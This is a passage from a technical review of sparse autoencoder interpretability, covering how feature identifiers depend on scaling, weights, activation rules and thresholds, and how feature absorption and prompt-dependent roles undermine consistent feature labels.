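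He and colleagues avoid this by building the constant into the published weights. Dividing each encoder bias by S turns −0.5 into −1.25, and the raw vector (2, 0) then gives 0.75, −1.25 and −0.05. The right feature fires, with an activation 2.5 times as large as before. Both versions of the dictionary are correct, but an activation of 0.3 in one is 0.75 in the other, so a cut-off chosen for one version, such as 0.5, should not be reused unchanged for the other.

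Comparing two models requires choosing whose average to use for normalization. Galichin and colleagues scaled each model's activations by their own size when they compared active features. Du and colleagues subtracted one mean and divided by one scale, both computed from all the checkpoints together. Either choice can be defended, but they can give different results. If fine-tuning only doubled the length of every vector, for example from (1, 0) to (2, 0), feature 1 would rise from 0.5 to 1.5 with a shared scale of 1 but stay at 0.5 with separate scales.

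### The dictionary's weights

While a dictionary is still in training, the feature at any index can still change. Most features shift gradually, but dead ones can change abruptly. Bricken and colleagues found that some features stopped firing during training, which wastes space in the dictionary. They periodically checked for these features and reset their encoder weights to match data points that the dictionary was reconstructing poorly, a procedure they call resampling.

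Suppose feature 2 of the toy dictionary fires on French text early in training, and someone labels it using a saved checkpoint. Later, feature 3 fires on French text instead, and feature 2 stops firing. Because the vector (−2, 0) is badly reconstructed, the training code resets feature 2's encoder vector to (−1, 0). Feature 2 now has an activation of 1.5 on that vector and zero on French text, so its label is wrong even though its index hasn't changed.

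Resampling remains in use. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) describes a dictionary of 1,024 features for a network that generates candidate drug molecules. Starting with the twentieth pass through the data, the training code resamples up to 2 percent of the features, or about 20 indices, every ten passes. Other groups revive dead features more gradually. Bussmann and colleagues add a loss term that trains the dead features, usually the 512 with the highest scores, to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. The term has a small weight, typically 1/32, so it moves a dead feature towards a new direction over many steps. With either method, an identifier should not go into a paper until training has finished and the weights are final.

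A trained dictionary can also be trained further. Kissane and colleagues adapted their base Mistral dictionary to the chat model with 5 million tokens, instead of the 800 million used for a new one, and got comparable reconstruction. Each feature in the adapted dictionary keeps its old index, but how much of the old feature remains has to be measured. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) describes a method that retrains a dictionary in stages as the model changes, aiming to keep each index referring to the same concept. The cosine similarity between a feature's old and new decoder vectors shows how far it has moved. The method assumes that the model has changed feature by feature, rather than rotating its whole activation space. If a dictionary doesn't start from an earlier one, there is no reason to match their features by index, because the numbering is arbitrary,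 as Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues also note in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026).

Gupte and colleagues found a case where retuning a dictionary to a changed model removed most of the reconstruction gap but did not restore the individual features. They retuned the dictionary after each round of training the model on generated text, then trained simple classifiers to detect concepts from the features. On Pythia-160M, classifiers that could use the whole dictionary did about as well as on the control model, but those limited to the best one or two features did worse, even after retuning. The information was still there, but spread over more features. The same test on Gemma 2 2B showed no such lasting loss.

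Gupte and colleagues explain how this can happen using a simplified autoencoder with no sparsity rule. Suppose its two decoder vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a concept lies along the horizontal axis. The vector (2, 0) has coordinates 2 and 0, so the first coordinate alone represents the concept. If both decoder vectors turn by 45 degrees, the coordinates become 1.41 and −1.41. The reconstruction is still perfect, but each coordinate now represents part of the concept. The decoder vectors of a real dictionary can't turn as freely, because its activations can't be negative and only a few can be active at once. The example shows that features can change while reconstruction stays good, and the Pythia result suggests that this sometimes happens in practice.

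A dictionary can also become unavailable. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* introduced a dictionary that people could explore and use through the company's website and API, but Goodfire deprecated the demo interface and the API in February 2026. When such a service closes, an identifier that works only through it still refers to something, but nobody outside the company can look it up. Downloaded weights don't have this problem. For example, *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) takes its features from a publicly available dictionary for layer 50 of the same Llama model.

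Hosted copies may also be incomplete. Goodfire removed about 3.5 percent of the features from this dictionary, and about 30 percent from an earlier one for Llama 3.1 8B, because they were harmful or dead. A removed feature's index refers to nothing in the public copy. If a provider renumbered the remaining features to close the gaps, every index after the first gap would refer to the wrong feature.

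### The activation rule and its threshold

Under TopK, as the first section showed, a feature has to compete with the others in order to fire. The toy dictionary's scores on two vectors show how this can mislead a researcher who compares prompts:

| Input | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Fires under ReLU | Fires under TopK, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0) | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.22 | 1 and 3 | 1 |
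| (1.2, 1.6) | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1, 2 and 3 | 3 |

Feature 1 scores 0.7 on both vectors, but under TopK it fires only on the first, because feature 3 reaches 1.5 on the second. A researcher who sees feature 1 inactive on the second prompt might conclude that its concept is absent, although the evidence for that concept is as strong as on the first.

With the dictionary and k frozen, TopK is still a definite function of the vector, but the function for feature 1 includes the weights of every other feature. If a provider deletes feature 3, feature 2 starts to fire on (1.2, 1.6). If a user sets k to 3, feature 1 fires there as well. What an identifier refers to in a TopK dictionary therefore depends on the complete dictionary and on k.

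BatchTopK selects the highest scores across all tokens in the batch, so the same vector can have two active features or none, depending on the other tokens. Suppose k is 1 again and the batch has two tokens, so the two highest scores are kept. If (1.2, 0) is batched with (0.4, 0), on which every score is negative, the two highest scores are 0.7 and 0.22, and features 1 and 3 both fire on (1.2, 0). If it is batched with (1.2, 1.6) instead, the two highest scores are 1.5 and 1.1, both from (1.2, 1.6), so no feature fires on (1.2, 0).

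The single threshold with which Bussmann and colleagues replace the batch rule after training is an average of the smallest activations that survived in each batch:

θ = average over batches of (smallest positive activation in the batch)

The smallest scores kept in the two toy batches are 0.22 and 1.1, so θ is their mean, 0.66. A feature now fires whenever its score exceeds 0.66, whatever else is in the batch. Feature 1 fires on both (1.2, 0) and (1.2, 1.6), because its score no longer has to rank above those of other features or tokens. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows the same practice.

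Llama Scope also converts its TopK dictionaries to use a threshold, chosen so that k features fire on average. The paper's reason is that a feature should not stay inactive merely because others are stronger. The dictionaries' names still end in "TopK", as in L15R-8x-TopK, so a reader who goes by the name may apply the TopK rule instead of the threshold.

The threshold θ then becomes part of the identifier. Someone who has the weights but not θ must estimate it again, and the estimate depends on the text they use. If they used only batches like the second one, the estimate would be 1.1, and feature 1 would not activate on either vector.

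### What freezing secures

With all five parts fixed, feature i is a single function of the activity vector. Two groups that follow the same steps can then be sure they are discussing the same feature, even if they disagree about what it detects.

A fixed function does not guarantee that the feature means the same thing on every prompt or that the dictionary describes every prompt equally well. He and colleagues trained on passages of 1,024 tokens and tested on documents of 8,192 tokens. Over the last 1,024 tokens of each document, the reconstruction error was 12 percent higher than on the training data, and about 55 features fired per token instead of 50. In the experiments of Galichin and colleagues, switching from web text to chat text increased the unexplained variance by about 5 percent with the same model and dictionary. Switching to the chat model as well added only another 2 to 3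 percent.

### What a paper should publish

A name on Neuronpedia is a good start, but it does not contain the scaling constant or the threshold. A full record would contain the following:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, base or tuned, and the numerical precision |
| Site | The name of the hook in the code, whether layers count from 0 or 1, and whether the vector is taken before or after normalisation |
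| Input scaling | The formula and its constants, or a note that the weights already include them |
| Dictionary | A downloadable file of the final weights, with a version number and a checksum |
| Activation rule | The rule used after training, with k or the thresholds |
| Feature | The index, whether indices count from 0 or 1, and a copy of the feature's own weights |
| Test value | A short prompt, a token position and the activation to expect there |

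A saved copy of the feature's own weights protects against the dictionary being withdrawn. For Llama 3.1 8B, the copy is two vectors of 4,096 numbers each, plus a bias and perhaps a threshold, which fits easily in a supplementary file. This is enough to compute the feature's activation without the rest of the dictionary under ReLU or JumpReLU, but not under TopK.

The test value takes one line to write and catches most of the mistakes described above. For the toy dictionary trained with S = 0.4, the line would give feature 1's activation on the raw vector (2, 0) as 0.3. A reader who gets 1.5 has forgotten the scaling, and one who gets 0.75 has a copy with the scaling built into the weights.

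## Whether a feature responds to the same thing in every prompt

Premise 3 is that a frozen feature responds to the same concept on every prompt. A feature can violate this premise by firing on text that lacks the concept or by not firing on text that has it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 passages are about Texas, and a feature labelled "Texas" fires on 60 passages, of which 57 are about Texas. Its precision, the share of its firings that fit the label, is 95 percent, but its recall, the share of Texas passages on which it fires, is only 57 percent. A researcher who used this feature to count Texas passages would wrongly include only 3 passages but miss 43 of the 100 about Texas.

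### What a label checks

Researchers usually label a feature by collecting the texts on which it fires most strongly and asking a person or a language model what those texts have in common. In the example above, the top fifteen texts would almost certainly all be about Texas. The list can't include the 43 missed passages, because the feature didn't fire on them. The procedure therefore checks precision at high activations reasonably well but doesn't measure recall.

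Scoring the label on new text helps less than one might expect. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical test. One language model writes a description of the feature from up to 15 of the texts that activate it most. Another model uses the description to guess whether the feature fires on each of 100 other texts, half of which activate it and half of which are random texts that don't. The score is the share of correct guesses.

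Suppose 1 percent of all texts are about Texas and the feature fires on only half of those. About 1 in 200 of the texts on which it doesn't fire would then be about Texas, so more than three quarters of random samples of 50 non-firing texts would contain none. The label could score close to 1 even though the feature misses half of the relevant texts.

Random sampling can also miss a second trigger. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01 percent of tokens. A random validation set would probably contain neither. A description that mentions only Socrates would look perfect, because it would correctly predict that the feature never fires on that set. Adding texts that activate the feature reduces this risk.

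If a feature doesn't activate on text that fits its label, the label may be wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples. Neuronpedia labeled one feature as web development instructions, but the feature did not activate at all on texts written to fit that label. It responded to the Dart programming language. Another feature was labeled "third-person singular verbs", but it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Neither feature was necessarily inconsistent, since each may activate reliably on its own narrower trigger.

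### How often features fire on similar text

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoid the problem of bad labels by not using labels. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on texts similar to those that already activate it. For each feature, they collect 15 short snippets, 10 with the highest activations and 5 from a sample weighted by activation. They give these to GPT-4.1-mini, which writes 10 new snippets that keep what the examples have in common. The sensitivity score is the fraction of new snippets on which the feature fires.

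Most features scored well in a dictionary of about a million features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. But among 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, 82 fired on at most half of the new snippets, and 23 on at most a fifth. Ten snippets give only a coarse score, but chance alone can't explain these cases. If every feature fired on 90 percent of similar texts, each would have about a 1 in 600 chance of scoring 0.5 or lower, and we would expect two or three such features rather than 82.

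The language model might have written poor imitations, so Tian and colleagues asked human annotators to compare snippets with a feature's real examples, without telling them where each snippet came from. The annotators judged 79 percent of the generated snippets that had failed to activate the feature to be indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83 percent of snippets that did activate it. Still, of the eight features with well-scoring labels and a sensitivity of zero, three may have failed because the new snippets put the relevant word at the very start, with no text before it.

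Sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow. On average, features activated on 92 to 94% of similar texts in dictionaries of about 65,000 features, and on 85 to 87% in dictionaries of about a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in seven dictionary designs, including the Matryoshka design, which *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced to make a dictionary reconstruct well at several sizes at once. Among dictionaries of the same size, those with more active features per token had higher sensitivity.

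These averages mostly leave out rare features and those that need long contexts, so they aren't averages for a whole dictionary. To be included, a feature had to fire at least 15 times in 2 million tokens, and at least 90 percent of its examples had to keep activating it after being cut to a few words on either side. The two filters removed 51 percent of the features at the smallest dictionary width and 79 percent at the largest.

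Sensitivity is also measured on new texts modeled on the feature's own examples. If a "harmful request" feature fires only on requests about weapons, the new texts will be about weapons too, and the feature can get a perfect score. To detect that kind of gap, researchers need a concept they can identify in a text without using the feature.

### Feature absorption

The first letter of a word is such a concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, used it to show that a feature can have systematic exceptions, and to explain why training produces them. Suppose a model represents "starts with L" along (1, 0) and "lion" along (0, 1). Its activity is (1, 0) on "lamp", which has no direction of its own in this example, and (1, 1) on "lion", which also starts with L. Two dictionaries with two features each, and biases of zero, can both reconstruct these vectors perfectly:

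| Dictionary | Encoder vectors | Decoder vectors | Activations on "lamp" | Activations on "lion" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Absorbed | (1, −1) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

In the second dictionary, the "lion" feature's decoder vector includes the "starts with L" direction, so the reconstruction still encodes that "lion" starts with L even though the "starts with L" feature does not activate. That feature actually responds to "starts with L, except lion". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

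Training favours the second dictionary because it needs one active feature for "lion" instead of two. Chanin and colleagues prove this for a whole range of dictionaries between the two. Let δ run from 0 (separate) to 1 (absorbed), with encoder vectors (1, −δ) and (0, 1) and decoder vectors (1, 0) and (δ, 1). Reconstruction is perfect for every δ, and the average sum of activations is

p(L without lion) + (2 − δ) × p(lion)

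which falls steadily as δ rises. If 25 percent of tokens start with L and 5 percent are "lion", it falls from 0.30 to 0.25. The proof leaves the length of the decoder vectors free, but the conclusion survives if they must have length one, as in Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries. The "lion" feature then needs an activation of about 1.41, which is still less than the 2 that separate features use.

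Chanin and colleagues found absorption when they trained small dictionaries on artificial data with these frequencies, but the dictionary recovered each concept cleanly when the same concepts occurred independently. Absorption also appeared under BatchTopK, which has no penalty on activations, because turning off the general feature lets another feature be active in its place.

Absorption can be partial. In a variant where the general concept's strength varied, the feature for that concept had an activation of 1.00 when the concept appeared alone at strength 1. When the specific concept was also present, the activation fell to 0.22, and it reached zero once the general concept's strength dropped to 0.75. A low activation can therefore mean either that a concept is weak or that another feature represents most of it.

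### A real case: "short"

Chanin and colleagues used prompts that ask for a word's first letter to look for absorption in Gemma 2 2B. At layer 3, in a dictionary of about 16,000 features, feature 6510 seems to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low, is 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell that word. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

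To check that feature 1085 carries the spelling information, they compared its decoder vector with a linear probe for "starts with S". The cosine similarity was only 0.12, about a fifth of feature 6510's, but feature 1085 fired on "short" about five times as strongly as feature 6510 usually fires, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Switching feature 1085 off greatly reduced the model's preference for the letter S over other letters. After they removed the probe's direction from the feature, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the part of the "short" feature that encoded the word's first letter.

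### The absorption rate

Absorption is harder to count across a dictionary when several features legitimately share a concept. At layer 0, one feature fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". This is feature splitting, and neither feature should count as failing when the other fires.

Chanin and colleagues separate the two cases with k-sparse probing. They first train a classifier on all the features' activations, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. Then, for each k from 1 to 15, they train a new classifier on only the k features with the largest weights. If going from k to k + 1 raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, they count the added feature as part of the split. For the letter L, the second feature raised the score by about 0.08 and later ones added less than 0.01 each, so L has two main features.

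They then look for tokens on which all the main features are silent but a linear probe on the model's activity still recognises the letter. A token counts as absorbed if one other feature has the largest effect on the model's answer, leads the next feature by at least 1.0, and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. Finally,

absorption rate = absorbed tokens / tokens that the probe classifies correctly

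For example, if the probe recognises 1,000 L tokens and the main features miss 150 of them, 60 of which meet the conditions, the absorption rate is 60 out of 1,000, or 6 percent.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including ones for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. Allowing more active features didn't solve the problem, because the first-letter features had better recall but worse precision. No dictionary's best feature performed as well as the linear probe.

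The measure probably understates the problem because it doesn't count cases where several features share the absorbed information or where the main feature still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the first-letter information to another token. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a version that counts partial cases by measuring how much of the probe's direction comes from features other than the main ones. The paper also extends the test from first letters to families of concepts.

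### Later work on absorption

A feature that absorbs tokens from a broader one can also respond to tokens outside the broader category, unlike "short", which is a special case of "starts with S". *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* examined 36 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B on about 169,000 tokens. In one of them, the main S feature missed 682 tokens that start with "s", and a single other feature absorbed 306 of these. That feature responds to the letters "st" anywhere, as in "RestController", and only 56 percent of its tokens start with "s". Across the dictionaries, about half of the tokens that activate an absorbing feature do not start with the letter concerned. Where the two features overlap, the dictionary uses the more specific one.

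Only 19 percent of the tokens that a letter's feature missed met the paper's definition of absorption, although the share was 50 to 71 percent in some of the larger and sparser TopK dictionaries. Other misses occurred because the model itself encoded the first letter weakly, as with many Indonesian verbs. In TopK dictionaries, the letter's feature usually scored above zero on an absorbed token, but other features outranked it.

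The same paper questions whether "starts with S" was the right label. A typical letter feature also favours tokens with the letter in second place, so "the letter near the start" describes it better. The feature for "b" also fires on "getBean" and "listBox". A language model's description of that feature scored 0.93 on a balanced held-out sample, but its F1 score was 0.55 on the whole vocabulary, which contains far more tokens that it could wrongly match.

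Some apparent errors come from comparing a consistent feature with the wrong human concept, so they don't show that the feature is inconsistent. But premise 3 requires a single concept that people can describe, and descriptions often failed. In a random sample of features, a language model generated a rule for 79 percent, but only 26 percent passed a held-out test. The tokens came from a spelling task, so the test may have been unfair to features that depend on longer contexts.

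Absorption also occurs in dictionaries for image models. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, found that a specific feature sometimes stops a general one from firing. They also found a "soft" form, in which the general feature keeps firing but weakens as the specific feature gets stronger. For example, a "tennis" feature might activate less on a photograph with a very clear tennis racket. A researcher who compared activations would wrongly conclude that the photograph had less to do with tennis.

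The reverse can happen too, with one general feature replacing several specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this is cheaper under a penalty λ on each active feature. If k related specific concepts are present at once and each differs from the shared direction by an amount α, the general feature wins when

λ > α² × k / (k − 1)

Using one feature avoids k − 1 penalties but leaves an error of α² for each concept. With k = 3 and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. In all 30 synthetic-data settings that Zhang and colleagues tested, the switch occurred within 15 percent of the predicted value.

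### Mixed and duplicated features

In October 2026, Zhang and Wang proposed a framework for judging whole dictionaries. They ask for one concept per feature, one feature per concept, coverage of all the relevant concepts, no dead features, and few active features on any input. They argue that an average over all features can hide failures, because a few features account for much of the activation. They define a feature's dominance on an input as its share of the total:

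ρᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x) / (f₁(x) + … + fₙ(x))

In the median dictionary, which had thousands of features, the ten that fired most often accounted for 7.8 percent of the activation on an average input.

In their test, a language model ranks three texts by how strongly they activate a feature, given only the feature's description. The texts come from the bottom, middle and top of the feature's activation range, so a description that fits only the strongest examples scores lower. Random guessing would succeed one time in six. Zhang and Wang applied the test to over 28,000 features sampled from dictionaries in a collection of more than 600. The most dominant quarter of features averaged 61.8 percent, and the rest averaged 64.1 percent.

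That gap is small, and for two of the seven designs, including JumpReLU, it was not significant. It was larger for BatchTopK, where the most dominant quarter of features scored 61.5 percent and the least dominant quarter 69.9. A wrong ordering could also come from a poor description rather than a mixed feature. To rule this out, Zhang and Wang trained 210 dictionaries on synthetic data with known concepts, and again the dominant features were less likely to fire within a single concept. The overall level of the scores may matter more in practice. Even a description that predicts well whether a feature fires may be poor at predicting how strongly it fires, which is a problem for anyone who averages activations across prompts.

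Dominant features also had more near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang counted pairs of features whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median dictionary, features in the most dominant quarter belonged to 1.64 times as many such pairs as the average active feature.

Some of these pairs fire on different text, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. A dictionary might, for example, have no general colour feature, only several features that each respond to colour in a particular context. In one real dictionary, feature 41902 fires on "the" and feature 46571 fires on possessives such as "my" and "whose". On a sample of text, they fired 316 and 57 times respectively but only 7 times together, and their decoder vectors had a similarity of 0.74. Each has a consistent trigger, so neither violates premise 3 by itself. But a researcher who treats one of them as the model's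 only feature for what they share could wrongly conclude that the shared content is absent when that feature doesn't fire.

### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

We may still learn little about the model from a label that predicts when a feature fires. In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues tested this by training dictionaries with some parameters frozen or constrained. One version kept its decoder vectors fixed at random values. Another, which they call soft-frozen, kept each decoder vector at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (within about 37 degrees). The third kept its encoder vectors fixed at random values and learned only its thresholds and decoder.

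On the interpretability test described earlier, the soft-frozen dictionaries scored 0.87 and fully trained ones 0.90. The best constrained versions also came close to fully trained ones on two other common tests, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 at editing facts in the model without disturbing related ones.

Soft-frozen vectors can move somewhat, but not far enough to reach a direction chosen in advance. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and in a space that large, almost all random vectors are nearly perpendicular to any given direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that even one of 73,728 decoder vectors could reach an arbitrary direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. If the model has true feature directions, these dictionaries almost certainly didn't find them, yet the dictionaries' features were still easy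 to label.

The labels still had value, because the descriptions of features in the soft-frozen dictionaries predicted when those features fired on the test texts. These dictionaries had fully trained encoders, and the encoder determines when a feature fires. The version with random encoder vectors is therefore a better control for triggers. It did much worse, with only about 30 percent of its features scoring above 0.7, so training does make triggers easier to describe. But some random triggers are also easy to describe, so a good score for one index can't show that training found something meaningful there.

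A synthetic experiment in the same paper points the same way. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activity from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare, and trained four designs on it. All four explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, nearly all common ones, and TopK recovered 43 percent. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a case against the method. (Dictionaries trained on models with random weights provide a related control, discussed in "What happens to features when the dictionary is retrained".)

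Readers can use a well-scored label to predict when the feature at that index fires on text like the test set. They can't infer from the label how much of the concept the feature misses, how the feature's strength varies, or whether the model itself has a corresponding unit.

### Reliability within a family of prompts

A feature that responds to several things across all text may respond to only one of them on the prompts a researcher studies. For example, the toy feature fires on both Texas and French. If 1 percent of web pages are in French and 0.1 percent are about Texas, about ten of every eleven firings are on French text. In a set of English questions about American states, every firing is on Texas. The feature's precision therefore depends on which texts are used to measure it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* counts a concept as separated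 if no other input in the chosen data makes the feature fire, even if inputs outside that data do.

This is a good reply to the complaint that features are mixed, provided that the researcher says which family of prompts the claim covers and tests the feature on those prompts. A result from one set of texts can carry over badly to another, as with the "b" description, which scored 0.93 on one set and 0.55 on another.

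Narrowing the set of prompts improves recall less than it improves precision. A set of English spelling questions may exclude every false trigger of feature 6510 and still include "short", which the feature misses. Grouping several features can recover some missed cases, but the group may have to be large. In one type of TopK dictionary with about 65,000 features, a letter had about 79 absorbing features, and 26 of them accounted for only half of the absorbed tokens.

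The effect of missed cases depends on whether they are random. If a feature misses 14 percent of relevant prompts at random, a count will be 14 percent too low on average, but a comparison between two large groups of prompts will still be fair. Absorption makes a feature miss the same words every time, so feature 6510 could appear in only one of the attribution graphs for "short" and another word that starts with S, even though the model represents the first letter of both. Before attributing such a difference to the model, a researcher can train a linear probe for the concept and check whether it detects the concept where the feature is inactive.

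## Whether a feature plays the same role in every prompt

A feature's role is its effect on later features and on the output. Premise 4, that this effect is the same on every prompt, matters most when researchers compare attribution graphs, because the graphs show these effects. If the same feature appears in the graphs for a question about Texas and a question about California, this shows only that the feature fired on both prompts and that pruning kept it both times, not that the two computations share a step.

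### How frozen weights can have opposite effects

The direct influence of one feature on a later one, e′ · (J d) per unit of activation, also scales with the earlier feature's activation a:

influence = a × e′ · (J d)

The decoder vector d and the encoder vector e′ are the same on every prompt, but a and the Jacobian matrix J are not.

Suppose d is (1, 0), e′ is (1, 1) and a is 1. If J is the identity matrix on the first prompt, the signal arrives unchanged as (1, 0) and the influence is +1. If J flips the sign of the first coordinate on the second prompt, the signal arrives as (−1, 0) and the influence is −1. The earlier feature therefore excites the later one on the first prompt and inhibits it on the second, even though the weights and the activation are the same. Its average influence over the two prompts is zero, which is also the average for a feature that has no influence on either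 prompt.

Attention can produce such a flip. Between two sites at the same token, J is the identity (the part the residual stream carries forward) plus a contribution from each attention head in between. Suppose there is one head, which turns (1, 0) into (−2, 0) and gives this token an attention weight of w. The first coordinate becomes 1 − 2w, which is 1 when w is 0, 0 when w is 0.5, and −1 when w is 1. The head's weights are frozen too, but the model computes w afresh for each prompt. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature's influence is a sum of several such terms, one for each layer it writes to, and the balance between them can also change between prompts.

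A feature's influence on the final answer also varies with what else contributes to it. *Circuit-Diff* measures influence as a node's share of everything that contributes to the answer's score. If a feature contributes 2 out of a total of 8 on one prompt and 2 out of 20 on another, its share falls from 25 percent to 10 percent.

How strongly a feature fires is a poor indicator of how much it influences the output. Birardi (2025) found a correlation of only 0.02 between the two in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, the first version of the paper that Birardi and Paulo revised in June 2026.

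A feature's role also depends on which output a graph explains. For each prompt, Palit and colleagues built one graph for the model's next token and another for the score of a linear probe. On toxicity prompts in Gemma 2 2B, switching off the features that appeared only in the probe's graph lowered the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 but never changed the next token. Switching off those that appeared only in the next-token graph changed the next token every time, while the score fell only to 101.8. Switching off the features that appeared in both graphs lowered the score to 36.5 and changed the next token on 38 percent of prompts. The separation was less clean for truthfulness, where switching off the probe-only features changed the next token on a quarter of prompts.

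### Comparing graphs by feature instead of by node

Researchers match graphs by feature rather than by node because rephrasing a prompt shifts its token positions. But pooling a feature's nodes discards their positions, and a feature may act differently on the subject of a sentence than on the last word.

*Circuit-Diff* includes a tool that pools features over several phrasings of one fact, to find those that change when the method edits the fact. For each phrasing, the tool divides a feature's summed score by the median for that prompt, and records whether the feature's activation mostly rose or fell after the edit. It discards any feature that rose on one phrasing and fell on another. The remaining scores then go into a power mean:

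pooled score = (average of scoreᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = ½, the tool gives higher scores to features that change on many phrasings, and with p = 2, to those that change a lot on any one of them. A feature that scores 5 on each of two phrasings has a combined score of 5 with either setting. A feature that scores 0 on one and 10 on the other has a combined score of 2.5 with p = ½ and about 7.1 with p = 2.

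Discarding features whose activations change in inconsistent directions is a sensible precaution, but it makes the remaining features look more consistent than the dictionary as a whole. The filter checks only changes in activation, so a feature whose influence changes sign can still pass. Because the tool first sums a feature's changes within each prompt, a rise at one token can cancel out a fall at another. *Circuit-Diff* releases the tool without evaluating it, so nobody knows how many features the filter removes.

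The same work shows that an identifier can recur for reasons unrelated to the knowledge under study. Over 25 edits, feature 7269 at layer 18 was among the top features for four, all about France, and it promotes French words. Feature 12622 at layer 7 recurred more often, appearing among the top features for 12 unrelated edits. The examples that activate it most strongly have no clear theme, and it acts at the edited subject, in the layers that the editing method changes. *Circuit-Diff* suggests that it responds to the edit itself.

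### How often features keep their group

Birardi and Paulo made the most direct comparison of features' roles across graphs. They used Gemma 2 2B with a single cross-layer transcoder, and prompts from four factual domains: capitals of US states, books, products and paintings. A typical prompt is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model should complete with "Austin".

To find what each feature does, they run the model on "probe prompts", which keep the original sentence structure but change the content, and record the tokens on which the feature fires most. Fixed rules then sort the features by type. Some detect a word or a concept, while others are active across a whole phrase and seem to represent a relationship. A third type, found in later layers, fires on small words such as "is" and seems to promote a particular next word. These features get names like "say Austin".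 Features with the same type and name form a supernode.

This analysis selects features by their influence, but its rules for assigning them to supernodes use only activations and layers. A supernode is therefore a hypothesis about a feature's role, based mostly on what activates the feature. Two features in the same supernode could have different effects, and a feature could be in the same supernode on two prompts even if its influence changed sign between them.

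The table gives the main results. Overlap is the number of features in both graphs divided by the number in at least one. "Same supernode", "regrouped" and "inconsistent" are percentages of the features that the two graphs share. A regrouped feature moves to the corresponding supernode for the other prompt, such as from "Texas" to "California", and an inconsistent one moves to an unrelated supernode.

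| Domain | Overlap | Overlap, early layers | Overlap, late layers | Same supernode | Regrouped | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 0.465 | 0.543 | 0.293 | 76.6% | 16.2% | 7.3% |
| Books | 0.308 | 0.347 | 0.184 | 47.5% | 12.8% | 39.7% |
| Products | 0.364 | 0.496 | 0.164 | 65.2% | 16.5% | 18.4% |
| Paintings | 0.286 | 0.302 | 0.212 | 71.0% | 9.9% | 19.1% |

If two graphs have 100 features each, an overlap of 0.465 means that they share about 63 features, and an overlap of 0.286 means that they share about 44. Early layers overlap more than late ones in every domain, although for paintings the middle layers overlap slightly more than the early ones (0.311). Birardi and Paulo interpret this as a common backbone of early features, followed by late features specific to the answer.

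It isn't clear what the overlap figures compare, but they probably compare different items, such as Texas and California, rather than different phrasings of one question. Birardi and Paulo introduce them as a test of whether five differently worded prompts for the same answer use the same features. Five phrasings make ten pairs per item, which would give 500 pairs for the 50 states, 210 for the 21 books, 140 for the 14 products and 120 for the 12 paintings. The table lists 1,225, 210, 91 and 66 pairs, which are exactly the numbers of pairs that can be formed from the items themselves. Only the count for books fits both readings. The overlap between two phrasings of one question may well be higher than these figures.

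The 39.7 percent of inconsistent features for books may also be misleading. Birardi and Paulo think that much of it comes from their keyword matching, which handles names like "Anna Karenina" badly. If so, only the labels changed for those features. *Circuit-Diff* also reports that the released code that produced its tables lacks a filter described in the paper, which removes features that behave inconsistently across probe prompts. Leaving those features in would probably make the percentages in the "same supernode" column too low.

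### When "say Austin" becomes "say Sacramento"

Birardi and Paulo compare one pair of prompts in detail, one about Dallas and the other about Oakland. The two graphs share 148 features, of which 119 are in the same supernode in both graphs and 29 are not. Those 119 account for about half of the total influence in each graph. Another 55 features appear only in the Dallas graph, and 62 appear only in the Oakland graph.

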